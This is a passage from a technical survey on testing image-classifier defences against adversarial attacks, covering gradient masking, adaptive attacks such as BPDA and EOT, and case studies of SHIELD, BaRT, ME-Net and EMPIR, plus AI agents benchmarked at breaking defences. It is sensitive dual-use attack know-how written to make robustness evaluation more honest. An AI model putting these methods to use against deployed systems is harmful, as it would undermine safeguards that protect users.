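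Small additions can matter as much as the main attack. Tramèr and colleagues first reduced the accuracy of an ensemble based on error-correcting codes to just under 20%. They then brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarting each attempt five times, and counting a success if any image produced during the attack fooled the ensemble, even if the last one did not.

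The tester should then try attacks that work differently from one another, since PGD and its close variants tend to fail for the same reason. AutoAttack, for example, combines two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. Random search can succeed where gradients are useless, but current versions work poorly against randomised defences. A transfer attack also helps, preferably one using examples that an undegraded ensemble with the same architecture and training data misclassifies with high confidence.

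The results of different attacks should be combined image by image, and an image should count as robust only if the defence withstands every attack on it. If PGD breaks 60% of the images and a random search breaks 50%, the two together may break anything from 60% to 100%.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automates the choice of attacks. Its program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step of computation. The program chose attacks using one CIFAR-10 model per norm, and the researchers then applied the resulting sets without adjustment to 45 leading defences on RobustBench. In 29 cases the measured robustness was lower than anyone had found before. They present such a set as a minimum test for a new defence. The set does not replace an attack built around the degradations,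 because none of its attacks accounts for blocked gradients.

Finally, the tester should round each altered image to whole brightness levels, as in a real image file, and then compare it with the original at full size. No value may have moved by more than ε or left the valid range. Comparing the shrunken images instead would be an error, because altering the 8×8 picture and enlarging it to 32×32 also erases fine detail, and that loss can change individual pixels by far more than ε. After this check, the tester feeds the file to the actual defence, with its real rounding and fresh random numbers, and counts only the mistakes the defence makes in that test.

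### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking is so common that a tester should expect it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven owed their apparent robustness to designs that made gradients useless. Some used steps such as rounding, which left the gradients missing or wrong. Others made the gradients vary at random, or used very long computations in which the gradients shrank or grew out of control. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

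They list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no defence can truly do better than guessing. The ensemble based on error-correcting codes had reported almost 40% accuracy there.
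- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

One of the nine defences replaced each brightness value with a row of zeros and ones showing which thresholds it exceeded, and combined this with adversarial training. Under the designers' white-box attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%. Examples transferred from another network lowered it to 67%, though a working white-box attack should have lowered it at least as far. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same pattern in several defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training.

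Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat these five signs as a conclusive test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the signs do not cover every case of gradient masking. Passing all five checks is therefore weak evidence that a degraded ensemble with noisy modules is not masking its gradients.

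### Three combined defences under attack

In 2017, He and colleagues tested most directly whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations, adapting Carlini and Wagner's attack to each complete system, and measured the average L2 change the attack needed. They used 100 test images per dataset, excluding those the networks already got wrong. The attacks on the first two combinations succeeded on every image, and the attack on the last required only a small additional change.

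Feature squeezing is the closest of the three to a degraded ensemble. It compares one network's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. For each pair of outputs, the system adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it rejects the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold. If the network gives "cat" 90% for the original and 75% for the smoothed copy, and puts the rest on "dog" both times, the sum is 0.30, just under the threshold of 0.3076 that worked best for the designers on MNIST. The designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks, on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images.

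To attack it, He and colleagues followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together. They left the version with fewer colours out of the gradient, because rounding blocks it, but included it when checking whether an attack had succeeded. The average L2 changes were:

| System under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone (2×2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
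| Reduced colour depth alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Complete feature squeezing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attacking the combination required a change 23.3% larger than attacking reduced colour depth alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination appears weaker than reduced colour depth alone, though it should be at least as hard to attack, because an image normally has to fool the version with fewer colours as well to evade the complete system. The figure of 0.945 for reduced colour depth alone is probably too high. He and colleagues ran that attack's search on a network without rounding and relied on it happening to find an image that also worked after rounding. BPDA did not exist yet, and a better attack would probably have found smaller changes.

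The detector also gave the adversarial CIFAR-10 images lower suspicion scores than clean images, averaging 0.168 compared with 0.225, so no threshold could have caught most of them without rejecting many clean ones. Squeezing still offered some protection against this attack. The average change of 0.601 is nearly three times the undefended figure and exceeds today's usual L2 budget of 0.5, so some images would have counted as robust under that budget.

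The second combination, called specialists+1, uses networks trained on different sets of classes. For each class, its designers identified the classes that a network most often confused with it under FGSM attack. They trained one specialist on that group of classes and another on all the remaining classes. With ten digits, this makes 20 specialists, plus one generalist trained on all ten. If the generalist and every specialist able to recognise a class agree on it, the system returns that class. Otherwise it takes a majority vote and flags the image as suspicious if agreement is low.

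He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random as the target and added up the losses of all the networks that could recognise it. For each target, these were ten specialists and the generalist. The attack made all eleven agree on the wrong digit for every image, with an average change of 2.50, which is 81.2% more than the 1.38 for a single network. Part of the increase may come from aiming for a particular digit, because the single-network attacks could apparently succeed with any wrong digit. When the target was a digit that the network often confused with the true one, the average was 1.86. The result is evidence that an attacker could also fool enough modules of a degraded ensemble at once, although the eleven networks here all saw the undegraded image.

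The last combination joined three independently designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. One was trained to tell clean from adversarial images using the pixels, and another using the classifier's inner layers. The third estimated how typical an image's values in the final hidden layer were. He et al. merged the classifier and detectors into one function by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial", which the function returned whenever any detector flagged the image. They then ran the usual attack towards any other class. On CIFAR-10 the average change rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

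They suspected that transfer explained this result, and measured how often an example made to evade one detector also evaded another:

| Example made to evade | Evades pixel detector | Evades inner-layer detector | Evades typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The typicality detector added almost nothing, since examples that evaded either of the others nearly always evaded it too. Transfer between the pixel and inner-layer detectors was only about 50%, but the joint attack still needed little extra change. Low transfer between modules therefore means that an attacker who targets one module will often fail against another, but it does not make an ensemble safe from an attacker who targets them all at once.

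Ensembles outside image classification have the same weakness. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions and found that combining models did not guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers.

### Tests by AI agents

Once an attack on an image classifier has been coded, running it takes no skill. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break image classifiers' defences far more effectively than a person could by hand. Fitting the algorithm to the defence is difficult, and Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that this step could not be automated.

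Carlini and Tramèr later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI agents receive the code of published image defences and try to produce adversarial examples. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real research implementations and 87% of a separate set that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. The best single model named in the results, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations.

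An earlier version of the study by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) shows where the agents got stuck. It counted a defence as broken if accuracy fell below half of its clean value. The agents had to complete four steps for each defence. Of 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running as a single function, made 22 differentiable, ran FGSM on 13 and extended this to PGD on 11. Many early failures came from complicated image processing written in ordinary Python, which is how a designer might program a set of degradations. In one case the agent handled a non-differentiable operation by inventing a gradient unrelated to the defence, so the code ran but the attack made no progress.

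These scores come from models released by mid-2025. A search found no rerun with 2026 models, so the scores are best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do now. Work on language models suggests that progress has continued. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

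An agent's attack on a defence cost about $0.50 to $4 in 2025, so a designer can afford to have one try to break a degraded ensemble before publication. Supplying the ensemble as one clean, differentiable function removes the obstacles that stopped most of the agents in 2025. A successful attack proves that the ensemble can be broken, because anyone can check the altered images. If the agent fails, the designer should check its code for a wrong gradient or an unfinished search before treating the failure as evidence that the defence works.

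## Choosing how to degrade the image

Degraded ensembles mostly use five degradations: shrinking the image, blurring it, compressing it as a JPEG, dropping pixels and reconstructing them, and applying a random mixture of transformations. The usual argument for all five is that adversarial perturbations consist of fine detail, which a network does not need.

### What each degradation removes and costs

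Shrinking and blurring both remove fine patterns, and gradients pass through both unless the program rounds the result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how much clean accuracy networks lose when they are trained and tested on low-pass filtered images. On CIFAR-10 the filter kept the lowest 15×15 of 32×32 frequencies, about as much detail as a 15×15 picture can hold, and accuracy fell from 96.26% to 92.35%. On ImageNet it kept 45×45 of 224×224, and accuracy fell from 76.23% to 70.82%. Networks can therefore do without 78% of the frequencies in small pictures, or 96% in larger ones, and lose four to five points of accuracy. An 8×8 module like the one in the 2018 ensemble keeps less than a third as many frequencies as the CIFAR-10 filter, so it should lose more accuracy.

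Training on the degraded images matters a great deal. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images (shrunk and then enlarged), an ordinary network scored 73.17% and the network with the filter scored 91.56%. But the filter reduced accuracy under conditions that alter coarse patterns, from 89.97% to 81.91% on foggy images and from 82.25% to 69.17% on images with altered contrast. A builder who tests only on clean images will miss this drop in accuracy.

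A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and the gradient passes to whichever pixel supplied that median. *Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) applied this filter to ImageNet photographs without retraining the network. A 3×3 window lowered accuracy from 75.59% to 71.05%, and a 5×5 window lowered it to 58.48%.

JPEG compression removes detail more selectively. It separates brightness from colour, divides the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns and for lower quality settings. For example, suppose an attacker may change each pixel of a greyscale picture by eight brightness levels, and the picture is then compressed at quality 20 with the standard step sizes. If the attacker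 shifts a whole block by eight levels, the compressed block shifts by either five or ten. If the attacker instead raises and lowers alternate pixels, like a chessboard, the strength of the finest pattern changes by about 52. The step size for that pattern is 248, so in a smooth part of the picture the rounding erases the chessboard.

The rounding also blocks gradients, so an attacker needs a smooth approximation of it or BPDA. The drop in clean accuracy depends on the quality setting and the model. Das and colleagues measured 74.23% accuracy at quality 80 and 67.72% at quality 20, again without retraining. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that locate buttons and other items on a computer screen. JPEG at quality 75 lowered their accuracy by 4.95 and 0.79 points respectively, and a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 lowered it by 3.38 and 0.63.

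*ME-Net* (2019) drops pixels at random and estimates the missing values from the rest. It treats the image as a grid of numbers whose rows and columns largely repeat a few common patterns, so an estimate built from those patterns should keep the object and lose an irregular perturbation. Gradients pass through the random mask, but the estimation step blocks them. *ME-Net* reports that the method can even improve accuracy on ordinary images, but it can be slow, and one version takes about a second per image.

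The most drastic option applies several transformations, only some of which let gradients through, in a random order and at random strengths. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that one such design reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 65%.

### Are perturbations fine detail?

Early defences that used blur or JPEG stopped some adversarial examples, so many researchers concluded that the examples consisted of fine detail. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call this a fallacy and point out that most of the experiments used CIFAR-10.

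Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and computed the average spectrum of the perturbations that succeeded. Against an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Photographs consist mainly of coarse patterns, so these perturbations contain proportionally more fine detail than the picture, and a blur would remove much of them. But the perturbations that succeeded against an adversarially trained network were mostly coarse.

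A spectrum like this shows only which frequencies one attack changed, and the network may be just as vulnerable at others. To check, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the errors at each frequency. The patterns had an L2 norm of 4, far above the usual limit of 0.5, but were not optimised against the network. The ordinary network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore expect that an attacker could easily find adversarial examples by searching among coarse patterns, and they don't expect JPEG or any other method that removes fine detail to withstand such a search.

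Maiya and colleagues attacked networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and on ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 64×64 images) at 4/255. They then measured which of JPEG's 64 patterns in the perturbation most affected the network's output. For ordinary networks, these were the finer patterns on CIFAR-10, but the coarse and middle ones on the other two datasets. The difference persisted with another architecture, with resized images and with L2 attacks.

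They also removed patterns at random during training and tested the networks on normal images. Removing 90% of the 16 coarsest patterns lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the 16 finest had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Blur therefore offers little protection to a classifier of large photographs. The network hardly uses fine detail, so blurring the images barely lowers accuracy but also removes little that an attacker needs.

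Newer studies report more mixed results for CIFAR-10 but still don't support the assumption. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks vulnerable to both coarse and fine perturbations. The perturbations still did considerable damage after a filter removed either part. Tiny ImageNet networks were vulnerable mainly to the coarse part. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its architecture and training. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) cites evidence that attacks are stronger when they use both coarse and fine patterns.

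Perturbations work at whatever frequencies the attacked network relies on. Training a module on blurred images makes it rely on coarse patterns, and an attacker who knows about the blur will use coarse patterns too. The 2018 ensemble was tested on CIFAR-10 examples made without accounting for its degradations, which is about the most favourable test a blurring defence can have. Designers still build defences around frequency. *Trans-defense* (2025), for example, trains a denoiser that works partly on an image's frequencies.

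### SHIELD and its four JPEG qualities

Das and colleagues proposed SHIELD, a degraded ensemble for ImageNet photographs. They started from one trained network and retrained four copies of it, on images compressed at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. SHIELD compresses each 8×8 block of a new picture at a quality drawn at random from these four, and the networks classify the picture by majority vote. Das and colleagues expected the random draws to make the compression harder for an attacker to estimate.

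They tested SHIELD with examples made for the original, undefended network. FGSM with a budget of four brightness levels reduced that network's accuracy from 75.59% to 18.40%, while SHIELD scored 59.29% on the same images and 72.11% on clean ones. The headline claim that SHIELD eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks refers to the share of lost accuracy it recovered against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Such examples only just cause an error in the network they were made for, so almost any disturbance undoes them. Saving them at quality 100, the mildest setting, already brought the undefended network back to 74.41%. The 94% is therefore due more to the fragility of the examples than to the strength of SHIELD.

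Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, ran the adaptive test, and several of SHIELD's designers took part. They replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and the vote with an average of the logits, taken over all 16 combinations of network and quality. They then ran 20 steps of PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 images, aiming for the class that the ensemble considered least likely. Repeating the attack with less information gave a rare measurement of what each piece of knowledge is worth:

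| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The architecture only | 38.1% |
| The architecture and the JPEG settings | 21.4% |
| The above, plus the weights of one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

In the third row, the attacker trained four substitute networks on compressed images and attacked those. SHIELD lost almost 17 points when the attacker knew about the compression, even though its weights stayed secret. Keeping the weights secret did prevent the attacker from choosing which wrong answer SHIELD gave. None of the attacks on substitutes produced the intended class, whereas the attacker who knew everything produced it for 64.3% of the images.

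Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too alike because they all derived from one network. Training them separately from scratch lowered the average cosine similarity of their weights from 0.64 to 0.42. The share of images given the class the attacker intended fell from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

They also found that SHIELD's published code unintentionally cropped each picture to its centre during testing. The original attacks ignored this crop, which was responsible for a significant part of the reported robustness. Leaving it out of the retest may also explain some of the drop in clean accuracy from the original 72.11% to 63.3%.

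### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Earlier researchers had broken combinations of up to three weak defences. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined many more. Their defence, BaRT, applies up to ten transformations to each picture, chosen at random from a set of 25 that includes adding noise, making colours coarser and changing the picture's frequencies. Raff and colleagues could always defeat each transformation individually, but they argued that no single perturbation would work against so many random combinations.

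The BaRT paper tests its defence against PGD combined with BPDA and EOT. NVIDIA reports that ImageNet accuracy under attack was 16% with five transformations and 36% with ten. The paper's claim of a 24-fold improvement compares the 36% with the 1.5% scored by an adversarially trained network, a very low baseline. NVIDIA also argues that the expense would deter attackers, since running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on its DGX servers.

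Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release the code or the weights. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and a budget of 16/255. To get past transformations without gradients, Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate them and used the gradients of the imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods:

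| How the attacker gets the gradients | Accuracy, nearly full BaRT | Accuracy, only transformations with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| From imitation networks, for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| By ignoring the transformations in the backward computation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exactly, wherever an exact gradient exists | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The attack worked less well with the imitation networks than without them. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels less than 11 positions away, so the network could not learn a crop, which moves pixels much further across a 224×224 picture. The imitation networks had also been trained on unaltered pictures, but in the attack they received pictures that other transformations had already changed. When several transformations were applied in a row, one bad imitation could spoil the whole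 gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tested the strongest version of the idea they could find. They kept only transformations with gradients and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each one was applied. The tuned defence had a clean accuracy of 89.04%. Their own attack reduced this to 6.34%, so the accuracies under standard EOT (70.79%) and AutoAttack with EOT (85.46%) had greatly overstated its robustness.

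The new attack changed three things. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits first and then maximises the margin M of the best wrong class over the correct one, computed from the averages:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x))$$

Gradients of this margin vary less from one set of draws to the next, so successive steps cancel each other less. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that travel through the network's skip connections, which pass a signal around a group of layers. It also adds momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Without momentum, accuracy stopped falling at 51%. Even the full attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off, so a 40-step test would miss most of its effect.

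On CIFAR-10, random transformations lost less of their effectiveness. The table below compares them with adversarial training at 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
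| Tuned random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |

At about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 15 points higher accuracy under attack than random transformations did. Combining the two was worse than adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues think this is because the 50-step attack they used in training was too short to find strong adversarial examples against a random defence. They did not try training with a thousand steps because they thought it would take too much computation.

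### ME-Net and the limits of random preprocessing

*ME-Net* tested its defence more carefully than most papers do, with black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks, and concluded that it was sound. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the tests handled randomness badly. The tests restarted PGD several times, but each step followed the gradient of a single random mask. The paper's two adaptive attacks did less damage than ordinary PGD with BPDA, a sign that neither suited the defence.

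Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which left accuracy at 35%, or 50% for a version with adversarial training. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, and accuracy fell to 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. The same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding *ME-Net* made the adversarially trained network less robust. Accuracy fell to 13% for a version with a different, slower estimation method.

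Tramèr and colleagues also looked for the source of the remaining 15%. They found that on CIFAR-10, the estimation method in the main version barely reconstructed anything, and its output looked almost the same as the picture with pixels missing. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network falls to about 0%. Training on incomplete pictures had apparently taught the network somewhat more robust features. This is some of the best evidence that training a network on poorer images makes it harder to fool, which is the idea behind degraded ensembles. However, the effect is small, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would remove it.

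Another defence in their study blended each picture with randomly chosen others, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and averaged the logits over 15 blends. Its designers had reported roughly 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. That attack computed several perturbations separately, none of which worked well, and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the gradient computation, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained network had scored 42.5% without blending.

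Random preprocessing inherently conflicts with clean accuracy. To classify clean images reliably, the network has to give the same answer under nearly every random draw. But a network that has learned to ignore the draws on clean images will often ignore them on adversarial images too, so one perturbation works against most draws. A network that is still sensitive to the draws misclassifies some clean images, as Tramèr and colleagues saw with *ME-Net*. Averaging over many draws corrects those errors but also gives the attacker a steadier function to attack.

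### What to expect from each choice

Shrinking and blurring should stop many static attacks, especially on small pictures like those in CIFAR-10. In *MissClick*, a mild blur reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at a particular wrong location to below 5% on both models, although those attacks were not designed to get past the blur. Against an adaptive attacker, a builder should count only on whatever robustness the network gains from training on coarse images, which has to be measured. The practical advantage of shrinking and blurring is that their gradients are exact, so a test is less likely to overestimate the defence.

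JPEG also does well against static attacks and reduces accuracy only slightly at high quality settings, but its rounding makes it easy to test too weakly. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked JPEG and BaRT adaptively on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers (a newer type of image network). Robust accuracy fell close to zero on all four models at a budget of only 4/255. Diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator removes noise that the defence has added, kept moderate robustness in the same comparison, but the result depended heavily on its settings.

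Tuning the strength of the preprocessing is unlikely to help. *GateDrain* (2026) studied a system in which a small model on a device handles the pictures it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. The attack runs up costs by making the small model unsure, so that it sends everything. With a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of PGD, adaptive attacks made the device send at least 99.8% of the attacked pictures to the cloud under all twelve preprocessing settings tested. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that transformations stopped some static attacks but gave brittle protection once the attacker included them in the search.

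Dropping and reconstructing pixels is hard to recommend. The reconstruction adds computing time and blocks gradients, and the robustness that remained seemed to come from training on incomplete images. Someone building such a defence could keep that training and leave out the reconstruction.

Random mixtures appear the most robust and are the hardest to test. On CIFAR-10 they lower clean accuracy by about 14 points and may provide real protection, but adversarial training provides more for the same loss of accuracy. Anyone who still wants to use them should follow Sitawarin and colleagues' advice to choose only transformations whose gradients can be computed exactly.

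## Degrading the network instead of the image

A designer can also leave the image intact and weaken the network. The main methods are to use fewer bits for the weights and activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next), add random noise between layers, switch off units at random, and prune the network (delete connections). Using fewer bits or connections also reduces the memory and computation a network needs, so several weakened networks together can need little more than one ordinary network. But the attacker's perturbation enters the first layer at full strength, so the network's layers have to stop it.

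### What rounding does to a perturbation

Networks usually store each number with 32 bits. A common way to use only k bits is to round a value a between 0 and 1 to

$$Q_k(a) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^k-1)\,a\right)}{2^k-1}$$

With two bits, an activation can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Weights can be negative, so the scheme rescales them first, and with two bits they can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1.

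*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) reported that networks with weights and activations of only +1 or −1 resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks. This may be because coarse rounding removes small changes. If an attack raises an activation from 0.40 to 0.48, for example, two-bit rounding turns both values into 1/3 and the change disappears. But if the attack raises it from 0.48 to 0.52, the rounded value goes from 1/3 to 2/3, which makes the change about eight times larger. Rounding therefore helps an attacker who can find activations close to a threshold.

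If only the weights are rounded, the attacker can compute exact gradients with respect to the image, because the result is an ordinary network with few distinct weights. Rounding activations blocks the gradient, just as rounding pixels does. This also interferes with training, so designers usually ignore the rounding in the backward computation, which is the simplest form of BPDA. An attacker can therefore reuse the gradient code that trained the network.

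### Hidden or removed?

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the two kinds of rounding. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at several precisions and attacked each one directly. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start. SPSA and ZOO estimate the network's gradients by comparing its outputs for slightly different images, rather than computing them. FGSM, BIM and SPSA were limited to an L-infinity change of about 0.03, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and ZOO looked for the smallest L2 change that would fool the network.

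| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 2-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 19% | 66% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 6% | 66% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 83% | 56% |

Coarse weights alone gave no protection, even at one bit. SPSA, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the accuracy of the network with one-bit weights and activations to 16%, although that network looked strong under FGSM and BIM. BIM's many steps also did no more damage than FGSM's single step. Both results are signs of gradient masking.

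ZOO fails against rounded activations because the rounding masks the slope, which ZOO estimates by moving one brightness value up and down by a tiny amount. The estimate is usually zero because no activation crosses a threshold, but when one does, the estimate is enormous. SPSA changes all the values at once, which Bernhard and colleagues think suits such a jagged function better.

Some of the protection may be real. The average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed rose from 0.58 at full precision to 0.78 with one-bit weights and activations, though it is unclear whether the remaining adversarial examples are really further from the original images or only harder to find. Using one bit also lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Using two bits lowered it by only two points, but the attack then needed an average change of 0.60, almost the same as at full precision.

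Galloway and colleagues had noticed the risk too. They found that binary networks without a scaling step masked their gradients much as defensive distillation did. That earlier defence had looked strong because it shrank the gradients attackers relied on.

### EMPIR

Low-precision networks seemed more robust but less accurate than full-precision ones, so *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) combines both in an ensemble. One full-precision network is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images, and two low-precision networks are meant to add robustness. For CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks have 2-bit activations, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit weights. All three networks have the same architecture, start training from different random weights and receive the same undegraded image. Each votes for one class, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes.

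The two extra networks need 4/32 and 2/32 of the ordinary network's storage, so the ensemble takes up about 19% more space than the ordinary network alone. Adding two full-precision networks instead would take up 200% more.

Sen and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, more than three times the standard 8/255. They ran BIM and PGD for 40 steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack for 50 steps with no fixed budget.

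| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-precision network | 74.54% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% | 13.38% |
| EMPIR | 72.56% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% | 48.51% |

EMPIR raised the average accuracy over the four attacks from 11.58% to 26.78%. More than half of that gain comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which should eventually succeed on every image because nothing limits the size of the change. EMPIR's 48.51% accuracy under this attack therefore means that the search failed on many images. BIM also did less damage to EMPIR than FGSM, although it takes 40 steps instead of one. Under PGD, the strongest of the four attacks here, accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

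The figures for the single network are also odd, because PGD at such a large budget should bring an undefended network close to 0%. The attack may have pushed each image away from the label the network gave it, rather than from the correct label. That would have corrected some of the network's original mistakes. The MNIST results fit this explanation, since the ordinary network misclassified 1.13% of clean images and had an accuracy of 0.77% under PGD. A tester can avoid the problem by attacking the correct label and counting an image as robust only if the model also classifies the original correctly.

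EMPIR also beat a network with PGD adversarial training, which scored 8.52% under PGD. But that network had trained on perturbations of up to 0.3, almost ten times the standard budget, so it was a poor comparison.

Sen and colleagues compared equal numbers of degraded and undegraded networks, a comparison missing from the 2018 degraded ensemble. On MNIST under FGSM, three low-precision networks scored 56.9% and three full-precision networks scored 31%, with clean accuracies of 98.8% and 99.2%. This is the right control, but FGSM is the wrong attack for it, because coarse activations interfere with FGSM whether or not they remove any adversarial examples.

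### The attack on EMPIR

Tramèr and colleagues expected gradient masking, but EMPIR's code already ignored the rounding when computing gradients. They therefore tried the simplest attack on the whole ensemble. They averaged the three networks' probability vectors and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.55% at a budget more than three times as large.

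The attack's loss depends on the average probability the three networks give the correct class, but the ensemble decides by vote. If the networks give the correct class probabilities of 90%, 10% and 10%, and the last two prefer the same wrong class, the ensemble is wrong. If the probabilities are 0%, 55% and 55%, the ensemble is right. The average is 36.7% in both cases, so the loss is the same.

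Tramèr and colleagues call the attack's success surprising and do not explain it. The mismatch may have done so little harm because a high enough loss guarantees success, even though the loss can rank two perturbations wrongly during the search. With ten classes, a network always gives the class it votes for a probability of at least 10%. If two of the three networks still vote for the correct class, its average probability must be at least 6.7%. Once PGD pushes the average below that, the correct class can't have a majority. Below 3.3%, it can't have even one vote, so it can't win a tie either.

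The loss also directs the attack towards the networks that still have to be fooled. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities they give the correct class and p̄ is the average, then

$$\nabla(-\log \bar{p}) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{p_i}{p_1+p_2+p_3}\,\nabla(-\log p_i)$$

If three networks give the correct class probabilities of 90%, 60% and 1%, their own gradients receive weights of about 60%, 40% and less than 1%. The network that the attack has already fooled therefore has almost no effect on the combined gradient, but its weight rises again if its probability starts to recover.

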